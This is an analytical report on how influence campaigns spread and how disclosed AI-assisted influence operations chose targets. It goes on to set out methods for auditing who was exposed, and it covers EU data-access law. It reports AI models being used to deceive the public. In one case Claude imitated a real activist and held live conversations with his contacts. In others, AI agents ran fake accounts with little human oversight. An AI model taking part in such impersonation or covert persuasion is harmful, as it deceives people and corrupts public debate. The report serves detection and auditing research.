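Seeding algorithms often assume that a message can travel through long chains of people. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) measured how often this happens, using about a billion cascades of links to news, videos, images and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. When someone posted a link, the researchers usually credited as the source the account that had posted it most recently among those the person followed.

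The average cascade contained 1.3 people, including the one who started it. About 99% of all posts came from the people who started cascades or from their direct followers. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people.

Large cascades could still have grown through long chains, so Goel and colleagues measured their shape:

structural virality = average number of steps between two people in the cascade

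Structural virality is the average number of reposting steps between any two people in a cascade. If 100 people all repost from one account, it is about 2. If 101 people form a single chain, each reposting from the one before, it is 34. Even among image and video cascades with at least 10,000 reposts, the median was below 3. Most very popular content therefore spread widely because one or more accounts with huge followings shared it. Petitions were more viral, with a median between 7 and 8.

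The people exposed to a post include the followers of everyone who reposts it. Suppose a fake account with 100 followers posts a false claim, and one of those followers, who has 10,000 followers, reposts it. The cascade contains only two people, but the claim enters about 10,100 feeds, and 99% of those potential exposures come from the repost. A campaign can therefore depend on other people's retweets even though almost all cascades are shallow. A few reposters with many followers can also determine who sees a campaign, wherever its own accounts sit in the network.

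### Ordinary accounts as cheap seeds

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) examined whether a campaign needs popular users to reach a large audience. The study covered 74 million cascades that 1.6 million Twitter users started in 2009, and used each user's followers and past success to predict how far their later links would spread. Users with many followers and a good record produced the largest cascades on average, but predictions for a particular user or link were unreliable, and adding ratings of how interesting the content was did not improve them.

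The researchers then compared hypothetical marketing campaigns in which each seed has this cost:

cost = fixed cost of finding and recruiting the person + $0.01 × number of followers

With no fixed cost per user, the least influential users produced more than 15 times as many reposts per dollar as the most influential. They were very cheap because they averaged only about 14 followers. With a fixed cost of $100 per user, those of roughly average influence were the best value. At about $1,000, the most influential users became the best choice because recruiting many small accounts was too expensive. Bakshy and colleagues treat these results as a hypothesis to test, since the prices were assumptions and users had chosen for themselves what to post.

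Small accounts have an advantage for reposts but not for direct exposure. At one cent per follower, a dollar buys 100 potential exposures whether the account is large or small, so any fixed cost per account makes large accounts cheaper per exposure. A campaign that wants people to see a message could therefore prefer large accounts, even at prices that lead a campaign seeking reposts to choose small ones. AI might lower the fixed cost per account, which would make small accounts even more attractive for reposts.

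### How recommendation feeds change who sees a campaign

On a platform that shows every post from followed accounts in chronological order, the follower network largely determines what people could see. A recommendation feed predicts which posts each user will respond to, moving some posts from followed accounts far down the feed and adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. As a result, an account with few followers can reach many people, and a popular account's post may reach only some of its followers.

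Potential exposure can therefore overstate or understate what a user saw. Suppose two users each follow accounts that share 200 campaign posts. The platform shows 10% of these to one user, who often clicks on similar posts, and 1% to the other. They see 20 and 2 posts, but a study of follower lists would record 200 for each. If the platform also shows the second user 30 campaign posts from accounts that user doesn't follow, the second user sees 32, more than the first.

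Experiments on feeds have produced mixed results. In the most comprehensive one that Budak and colleagues discuss, researchers switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. The usual ranked feed showed people more content from politically like-minded sources than this feed did, but less from untrustworthy ones. Switching feeds had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. Ranking might therefore help a campaign that used fake accounts resembling a user's political allies, but hurt one that linked to known fake news sites.

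Researchers gave bots the viewing histories of real YouTube users and had the bots follow the site's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan content than the users did. In another study, only 0.4% of recommendations led to extremist channels. These results suggest that users' own choices mattered more than recommendations, but the two are hard to separate because platforms base recommendations on users' earlier choices. All of this evidence dates from before mid-2024 and may not describe today's feeds.

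### Targeting, self-selection and ranking

A group may have been heavily exposed because the campaign targeted it, because its members sought out the content or followed people who shared it, or because the platform showed them more of the available content.

All three could make strong Republicans see nine times as much of a campaign as other users. But Eady and colleagues' figure is based on follower lists, so feed ranking can't have produced it directly. Ranking could still have contributed indirectly by influencing which posts people saw and retweeted. The main possible explanations are therefore the campaign's choice of conservative content and audiences, and conservative users' choices about whom to follow and what to retweet. The study can't separate the effects of these two.

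Schroeder and colleagues attribute the 2016 campaign's limits partly to the cost and slow pace of human work. If exposure was concentrated because a small group followed the accounts that retweeted the campaign, cheaper and faster posting with AI would not necessarily broaden its audience. AI would also have to change which communities the campaign entered or who shared its posts.

Different research designs can isolate each cause:

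| Cause | Comparison | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Randomly assign users to a ranked feed or one ordered by time | Accounts followed and campaign posts available |
| Self-selection | Give bots a person's viewing history, then compare recommended viewing with the person's own choices | Starting history and platform |
| Targeting | Compare people the campaign contacted with similar people it did not | Politics, activity and accounts followed before the campaign |

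Without an experiment, researchers can partly estimate how ranking affects who sees campaign posts if a platform's logs record both the posts available to each user and the posts it displayed. Suppose strong partisans have 90 campaign posts available on average and other users have 10. If the platform displays 10% to everyone, partisans see nine posts and others see one. If it displays 20% to partisans and 10% to others, partisans see 18 and others still see one, so ranking has doubled the ratio. But the platform may display more to partisans because they clicked on similar posts last month. Researchers using the logs would then attribute to ranking a difference that began with users' choices. Randomly assigning feeds would show how much ranking adds now, regardless of what led to that ranking.

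Targeting is the hardest cause of exposure to identify from outside, because the people a campaign approaches usually already differ from everyone else. Follower lists from before the campaign help by showing which ties already existed. Advertising settings, the order in which the campaign's accounts followed or replied to people, and the operator's instructions to an AI system would be more direct evidence of whom the operator meant to reach.

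## Whom disclosed AI influence operations tried to reach

Developers of AI models can read what people running influence operations ask those models to do. They look for these operations among their users, ban the accounts and publish reports on some cases. In the 2026 reports, operators selected people by place, demography, community or name, or tried to get journalists and other intermediaries to carry the message. None of the cases shows an operator identifying the central people in a network and targeting them first. Where there is good evidence that an operation reached a real audience, it usually did so through a news outlet or broadcaster that already had one.

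### Constituencies, villages and countries

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. The most elaborate geographic targeting was in Malaysia, where the operator had links to an Istanbul technology company that sold influence campaigns as a service. The operator used census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, aiming to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty.

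A constituency profile describes what kinds of people live in a district but not who talks to whom, and it doesn't determine who sees a message. The platform relied heavily on about 1,000 fake accounts on X, where an ordinary post can appear in anyone's feed, wherever they vote.

The operator's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. Clients could also set the number of artificial views for each account, and someone requested one million for the prime minister's. Artificial views don't expose anyone to the content, so an auditor who trusted the view counts would overstate how many people the operation reached.

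In Bangladesh, one person working alone produced false news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in a 2024 uprising. A program sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator wanted language simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and turned the text into video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Existing supporters' views shifted least in the persuasion experiments, but reaching them can still help keep a party's base loyal.

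A French advertising agency targeted whole countries. It ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Most of this material attracted little visible engagement. The Congolese page was the network's most popular early on, although under 4% of the articles were about Congo. But fake personas followed the network's accounts on X, and in the first weeks most of those personas had links to Congo, so the network may have created some of the page's popularity itself.

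### Communities and named individuals

Other operations looked for people who shared an identity, wherever they lived. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. In most of its output, the group told Americans that data centres were raising their electricity bills, but it also targeted overseas Chinese. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the US, the operators wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to speak about American policy failures.

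The same operators asked ChatGPT for insults to post at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Li was not necessarily the main audience for the abuse. Followers of a well-known account can also see replies to it, so an operator who targets one person may in effect be choosing that person's followers as an audience.

The most personal targeting was of people inside Iran, in an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently didn't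 know the account was AI-assisted. The operators used 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and once sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

Of the disclosed cases, this one comes closest to exploiting network position. By impersonating the activist, the operators took over his existing ties and the trust that came with them, which a fake account would have had to build. They didn't need to know whether he was central in any wider network, and the headline's audience was tiny by the standards of a social media campaign.

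An operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates chose people for their formal power. It compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and separate dossiers on United Nations investigators who had criticized the country's conduct in Sudan. It also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. A lawmaker can be worth approaching for one vote or one speech even if few people follow her online, so her centrality in a follower network would not reflect her value as a target. Anthropic could not confirm that the files or the testimony reached their intended audiences.

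### Editors, schools and unwitting staff

Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that AI helped operators produce more content but did not solve their main problem, distributing it. Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) dealt with that problem by getting other people to distribute the message.

In a campaign OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, operators in Iran invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US–Iran war and write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies two of the outlets. Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. At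 Daily Kos, an American site, one invented journalist posted in a community section that staff don't review before publication, so no editor was deceived there.

One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). That figure is an upper limit on its Facebook following and does not measure readership, and the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Still, the French agency published about 90 times as many articles on its own sites, with no sign of an audience that large. The Iranian operators also wrote batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

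The Russian operation, Dark Clark, worked in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators appear to have controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The centre hired local researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's assessment that these employees did not know they were working for a Russian group and that they, not ChatGPT, produced most of the centre's original content. The researchers were carriers who lent the campaign their work and reputations without having been persuaded of anything.

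The operators said in an internal report that, for one hoax in May 2026, they had posed as a regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

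The school event had taken place by the time the story reached Poland, so the story's central fact was true. A reader who checked would have confirmed that the event happened but not learned who had asked for it. The story could also reach people in Poland without their seeing a post from a Russian account. In the 2016 Twitter campaign, by contrast, ordinary users' retweets could be traced to accounts that Russia controlled.

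Another Russian operation used real experts' names without hiring them. Its website, the International Burke Institute, listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *the influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models did not generate the website's own content.

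### No sign of seeding by centrality

Anthropic saw the Malaysian platform sort voters by constituency and manage fake accounts. The platform's documents advertise a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but that sales language isn't evidence that the software calculated anyone's centrality. The profiles of people inside Iran recorded personal traits, which can suggest what to tell someone but not how many others that person could reach.

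Network analysis appears in two of the surveillance cases Anthropic disclosed. A unit linked to Iran's security services ran a social-network analysis of 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. An operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to map networks while looking for Uyghurs and others in Syria to recruit as informants. Both groups wanted information from the people they found, but the technique would be equally useful for choosing seeds. These cases show that state-linked operators can already do part of the work that a seeding algorithm requires.

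The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody does this. An operator can count followers or calculate betweenness with ordinary software and never mention it to a chatbot. But an operator may have little use for the calculation, because an editor with a large readership is an obvious starting point and can be found without mapping the network.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

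Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading to new communities |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news or broadcasting |
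| 5 | Amplification by prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The next table groups the main cases by how operators chose their targets.

| Operation | How it chose targets | Category | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian platform | Place and demography | 2 | Unverified counts from the operator's own dashboard |
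| 70 fake news sites | Country and language | 2 | Little visible engagement |
| Bangladeshi false news | Rural supporters of one party | 3 | Matching videos on several channels |
| Impersonation inside Iran | Named individuals and their contacts | 2 | Live conversations; one headline sent to over 30 people |
| Emirati operation | Lawmakers, journalists and UN officials | 3 | Activity on several platforms; delivery of the files unconfirmed |
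| Bogus Bylines, articles | Editors | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media users | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Dark Clark | Local researchers, schools and news media | 5 | Press coverage, official denials and a politician's response |

The lowest rating, Category One, went to two operations that stayed on a single platform. One wrote batches of 50 tweets made to look like grassroots opinion in Kenya. The other was a Chinese campaign about tariffs and technology. Most of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement.

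The categories record the kinds of places a message has reached, not how many people saw it or how often. Suppose a campaign shows 200 posts to each of 50,000 members of one online community. It produces 10 million exposures but is Category One. A second campaign that reaches 2,000 people once each is Category Five if one of them is a politician who repeats the claim in public, even if hardly anyone hears her. An operation's category is therefore not enough to determine its exposure concentration or the exposure gap between two groups.

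Small differences in rating don't mean much either. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it found activity on several platforms but no breakout. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three, yet Anthropic found no evidence that its videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them.

Operations can also earn a Category Four rating in very different ways. The Iranian articles earned it by appearing in outlets run by other people. An operation in the Central African Republic earned it largely through daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, a station created and funded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Local news outlets also carried some of the material, but the operation had a supportive broadcaster from the start. In a related case, four people used Claude to prepare content for Russian state media, with results ranging from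 a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports a pattern OpenAI sees in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years: those that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. That is plausible, but if "further" means a higher category, it is partly true by definition, since Category Four means getting into the news. Readership figures from the outlets would be a fairer test.

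### Campaigns run by agents

In most of these cases, people ran the operation and used AI for parts of the work. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, describes more automated campaigns. US officials and security researchers told the reporters that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages with minimal human involvement. The campaigns were crude, but the officials, who spoke anonymously, said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

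Three weeks later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility, and AI supplying volume, translation and variety.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. For Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, a swarm must adapt as well as coordinate, and opening accounts and posting coordinated messages does not show that the agents adjust to what happens. The Bangladeshi operation, for example, was automated and ran with little supervision. But it produced fixed batches, and a script could schedule the videos a month ahead, so it could not react to its audience.

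The best-documented Israeli case also had human help at an important stage. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation found that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, used AI agents to run about 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them. If his account is right, the agents did not create those accounts. He said that only about 1,000 worked and that their comments had not been very successful. He denied running an influence campaign and described the project as defensive research.

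The investigation is fairly good evidence that AI agents now do much of a campaign's routine work, but it doesn't establish that they choose audiences well. The only audience figure to emerge is in Haberler's *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti* (2026), a Turkish report on the investigation, which says the Iran-linked accounts had 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. Some of those followers may be fake, one person may follow several accounts, and the total doesn't show who they were.

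Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider who in African countries would first see an agent-run campaign. An estimated 36% of people there used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. The researchers expect direct exposure to fall mainly on this connected minority, who tend to be richer, more educated and more urban. They include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, who could pass a claim on through radio and conversation to people who have never been online. Those people would hear it from someone they knew, without the signs that might expose a fake account, and an online correction might never reach them. This is a forecast, but it matches how the Peruvian hoax spread.

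### Which operations become public

A developer such as Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign, choose targets and write posts, but once the campaign goes live, it depends on public sources and other companies for information. Developers' reports are therefore much better evidence of intended audiences than of actual ones. Operators' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. In reports to their superiors, the Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

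The ratings are low partly because Anthropic banned several operators before they had built an audience. The French agency's poor results may therefore reflect early detection as much as how readers respond to fake news sites.

The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. The table above therefore can't show what share of all operations target lawmakers or editors. Operators who run freely available models on their own computers are missing unless someone else discovers them. The agents in the *New York Times* investigation used Chinese models of this kind, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes them.

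Some audiences are also harder to identify than others. An investigator can find a planted article or an official denial with a web search, but it is much harder to find out who watched a video in a Bangladeshi village, or who heard a story on the radio in Bangui and repeated it at home. These people could be among the most heavily exposed in any of these cases and still barely appear in the reports.

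## Auditing who is exposed to an AI influence operation

An exposure audit measures who saw a campaign's content, how often and by what route. AI developers' reports and Breakout Scale ratings can't provide this information. No organization holds all the records an audit needs, and outside researchers have struggled to get the most important ones.

### The steps of an audit

1. Identify the campaign's accounts and content.
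2. Recover who saw each item.
3. Record how often each person saw it and by what route.
4. Attach each person's network position and group.
5. Compare the result with exposure to ordinary political content.

Investigators often find campaign accounts by looking for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to weaken this method by varying their wording and posting times. Real people may also post messages that a campaign wrote for them. An auditor can therefore grade accounts as confirmed, probable or possible, and report every result for each grade. The audit also needs a rule for content that spreads beyond the campaign's original posts. It might count copies and translations of those posts, but list news stories based on them separately.

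The simulator that Olejnik and colleagues built is a good model for the second step. It keeps separate records of publication, visibility and exposure, and links each exposure to the action that produced it. On a real platform, the closest equivalent to an exposure is a logged display. The auditor has to state what counts as a display, for example by giving a minimum time that a post must stay on the screen.

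A person can see an item because they follow the campaign account that posted it, because another account they follow reshared it, or because the platform recommended it from an account they don't follow. Platforms can also recommend reshares, so the audit should record who passed the item on separately from why the feed showed it.

Recording every repeat view lets other analysts decide how much repeats matter. In the simulator, each repeat view of an item can count for less than the view before it. If each counted half as much as the last, ten views of one post would add up to about two full exposures, while one view each of ten different posts would add up to ten.

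Auditors should record each person's network position and group as they were before the campaign. Otherwise, someone who gained 50 ties by following fake accounts would look well connected because of the campaign.

Heavy users see more of everything, so an audit needs a baseline to show how much of their exposure to a campaign is due to heavy use. In a simulation, researchers can get this baseline by running it again without the campaign. Auditors can't rerun a real election, so they need a substitute, such as political posts from accounts of similar size on the same platform in the same weeks.

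### Three measures

Exposure concentration, the group exposure gap and excess exposure each have a simple formula:

top-1% share = exposures of the most exposed 1% of people ÷ all exposures

group exposure gap = share of group A exposed at least once − share of group B exposed at least once

excess exposure of a group = its campaign exposures − (all campaign exposures × its share of baseline exposures)

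In the earlier example of 1,000 users and 10,000 exposures, the top-1% share was 70% and the gap between age groups was zero, although older users received about 8,500 exposures. If older users receive 60% of ordinary political content, we would expect them to receive 6,000 of the campaign's exposures, so their excess exposure is about 2,500. If they receive 85% of ordinary political content, their excess is about zero, even though they see most of the campaign.

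Excess exposure adds up to zero across all groups, because any group's excess is offset by shortfalls in others. It shows how a campaign's exposures are distributed among groups but not how many there are, so an audit should also report the total.

The top 1%'s share of exposures depends on who counts as the population. In the example, only 600 people saw the campaign, and the top 1% of those is six people. If the ten heaviest recipients saw 700 posts each, the six account for 42% of exposures, compared with the 70% that all ten account for. Two audits of the same campaign could therefore report very different concentrations if only one of them counted the people who saw nothing.

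### Why a panel of 1,500 is too small

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of the most exposed 1% of users are over 60. A random panel of 1,500 users, about as many as in the study of Russia's 2016 campaign, will contain about 15 people from that group. The usual 95% margin of error for a share is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

If half of the 15 heavily exposed people are over 60, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't tell whether older people made up a quarter of the heavily exposed or three quarters. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 385 heavily exposed people. If 1% of people are heavily exposed, that means a simple random panel of about 38,500. The 16,442 voters in the 2016 study of fake news would include about 164 heavily exposed people, for a margin of about 8 points.

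In a small panel, one person's participation can also change the top-1% share substantially. Suppose the 15 heaviest recipients account for 70,000 of 100,000 exposures, and one of them accounts for 30,000. Without that person, the other 14 would account for 40,000 of 70,000 exposures, and the share would fall from 70% to about 57%. The next-heaviest recipient would move into the top 15 but would usually add little.

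Oversampling means recruiting more of the people who are likely to be heavily exposed. Suppose an auditor can use public data, such as who has reposted the campaign, to flag 5% of users, who include 80% of the heavily exposed. A panel of about 15,500 people, 4,900 of them flagged, would then bring the error down to 5 points, which would otherwise take 38,500 people. If the flagged 5% included 95% of the heavily exposed, about 7,300 people would be enough.

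In the larger of these panels, the auditor recruits flagged users at about nine times the rate of others, so each flagged user must count for about a ninth as much as an unflagged user in the results. The auditor still needs the unflagged users because they are the only way to learn about heavily exposed people whom the flag misses, such as those who saw the campaign only through recommendations.

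A platform's own logs remove the sampling problem because they cover every account. But one person may have several accounts, some viewers are bots, and the logs may not record age or politics. An auditor could use the logs to find heavily exposed users, then invite a random sample of them to a survey that asks for the missing information. This only works if enough of them agree to take part, and people who distrust researchers may be both more exposed and more likely to refuse.

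### What each source can see

| Source | Whose exposure it shows | Repeats and route | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Every account on the platform | Both, if the platform keeps the records | Other platforms and conversation offline |
| Data donation, in which users share their exported records | Volunteers | Depends on what the export contains | Posts missing from the export |
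| Browser panel, in which software records what appears on screen | Volunteers | Repeats, and often the route | Phone apps |
| Test accounts run by researchers | No real person | Both, for the test account | The size and make-up of the audience |
| Follower-graph estimates | People who could have seen a post | Potential repeats; direct or reshared only | Ranking and recommendations |
| AI developers' records | No one; they show the intended audience | Neither | Operators who use other models |

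Platform logs are the best source for most of the audit, and they can also show users' positions in the network. AI developers have better evidence for the first step, because an operator may list its accounts or describe its audience while using a model. The best approach would combine the two, with a developer giving a platform the account names and text it had found and the platform looking up who saw them.

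Logs are less useful where much of a campaign's audience is offline. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a 2024–2025 survey of 38 African countries in which radio was the most widely used news source. They also warn that observers who gauge public opinion from social media may mistake a campaign's manufactured consensus for national opinion. Auditors in these countries would need to ask people what they had heard and from whom, although few will remember the source of every claim.

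### Access to platform data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers publicly accessible data. Article 40(4), which fully took effect in October 2025, covers non-public data. An exposure audit needs the non-public data, because public data rarely shows who saw a post.

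In principle, researchers can request almost all the data an audit requires. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as relationship networks, records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, archives of moderated content and the results of platforms' internal experiments. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data or that encryption prevents access, but commercial concerns aren't automatically a reason to refuse.

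The Article 40(4) route had not yet produced any data by mid-September 2026. Bruns (2026), citing a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that regulators had not approved any applications. They had received 49 by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

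One rejected data request covered a subject close to that of an exposure audit. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, where paid influencers and live streams seemed to have unfairly amplified some candidates. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including data security, the justification for the data requested, and proof that the applicants were eligible researchers. The proof of eligibility failed because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority.

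That authority was the Irish regulator, because TikTok, like most very large platforms, has its EU base in Ireland. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment was only advisory. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. Their request was one of the first, and regulators have published more guidance since.

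Even an approved request might not produce usable data. The DSA never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymized datasets. Aggregates would make much of an exposure audit impossible, because a table of average exposures by age can't show whether ten people in an age group saw 700 posts each or 7,000 people saw one each. According to Bruns, researchers must also apply separately for each platform.

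Bruns also notes that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. This might eventually let researchers request an AI developer's records, but it is unclear whether the designation would cover conversations in which an operator uses ChatGPT to draft posts rather than to search for information.

### Enforcement and risk assessments

The European Commission has so far enforced access to public data more than access to private data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X had only three part-time employees assessing access requests, and it accepted 4.7% of requests in May 2024. The Commission states in its decision that platforms can't charge eligible researchers for access when there is no dedicated alternative, require an institutional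 affiliation, or prohibit them from collecting public data with their own software. X filed appeals on 16 February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*).

If these rules survive the appeals, they will help researchers find campaign accounts and map who follows them. Researchers could then estimate exposure from the follower graph, as was done for Russia's 2016 campaign, but the rules would not give them a record of who saw the posts.

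The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, and to have outside auditors check their compliance, but these audits don't measure who was exposed to an influence operation. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) compares 12 services on four topics, which are guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Generative AI now appears throughout the assessments, but the figures often describe how much content is produced. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. That figure doesn't show how many people watched them, and Scott and Jahangir say it is unclear whether it covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

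Regulators sometimes use exposure figures. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not assess this risk adequately, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The case shows that a regulator can challenge a weak risk assessment. Regulators could use the same power to demand the top-1% share and group gaps for known influence operations, which can't be calculated from total impressions.

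Regulators have also begun to challenge how platforms rank content. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

### Access elsewhere

Researchers outside the EU can use Article 40, but their work must contribute to understanding risks in the EU. For public data, the Commission's decision on X allows a study to include other countries if this helps explain those risks. A study of how one operation treated voters in France and Brazil could therefore qualify, but a study of Brazil alone probably would not.

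An independent UK taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers without legal access to logs can still use donated data, browser panels and test accounts, but they would struggle to recruit enough volunteers to study the most exposed 1%.

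### How missed accounts bias the result

If an audit misses some campaign accounts but includes no accounts from outside the campaign, it will undercount exposures and can't overstate reach. It can still overstate or understate how concentrated exposure is and how much it differs between groups. Suppose the auditor finds accounts that produced 8,000 exposures, 85% of them among older users, but misses accounts that produced another 4,000, 25% of them among older users. The auditor will report that older users received 85% of exposures, when the true figure is 65%.

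Audits of AI influence operations are likely to generalize wrongly from the accounts they detect. Detection works best on accounts that behave alike. Accounts that adapt to each community may be harder to find and may reach a more varied audience. An audit could therefore describe the audience of the crudest part of a campaign and attribute it to the whole campaign.

Missed accounts also distort the baseline. If the audit counts their posts as ordinary political content, the groups they reach appear to see more of that content than they do, so the audit understates those groups' excess exposure. Limiting the baseline to known politicians and news outlets reduces this problem, though people who follow politicians may differ from those who see political posts by ordinary users.

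Auditors can estimate how many accounts they have missed by comparing two separate searches, a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = accounts in the first search × accounts in the second search ÷ accounts in both

If an AI developer finds 60 accounts, a platform finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 120. Together they have found 100, so about 20 are missing. The estimate assumes the searches are independent. If both tend to find the same carelessly run accounts, more than 20 will be missing.

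Wrongly including real people, such as supersharers of fake news, adds their followers to the campaign's measured audience. The confidence grades from the first step can show how much such errors might matter. If older users' share of exposures is 85% for confirmed accounts but 60% when probable ones are included, the result depends heavily on which accounts belong to the campaign.

### Why a gap doesn't prove intent

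Suppose 6% of older users and 2% of younger users saw a campaign. In this simplified example, users saw it only if a fake account contacted them, they followed it back, and the platform then showed them its posts. Each row of the table produces this exact gap, with the figure for older users listed first.

| Cause of the gap | Contacted | Followed back, if contacted | Shown a post, if following |
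|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 30% and 10% | 40% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
| Self-selection | 20% and 20% | 60% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Ranking | 20% and 20% | 40% and 40% | 75% and 25% |

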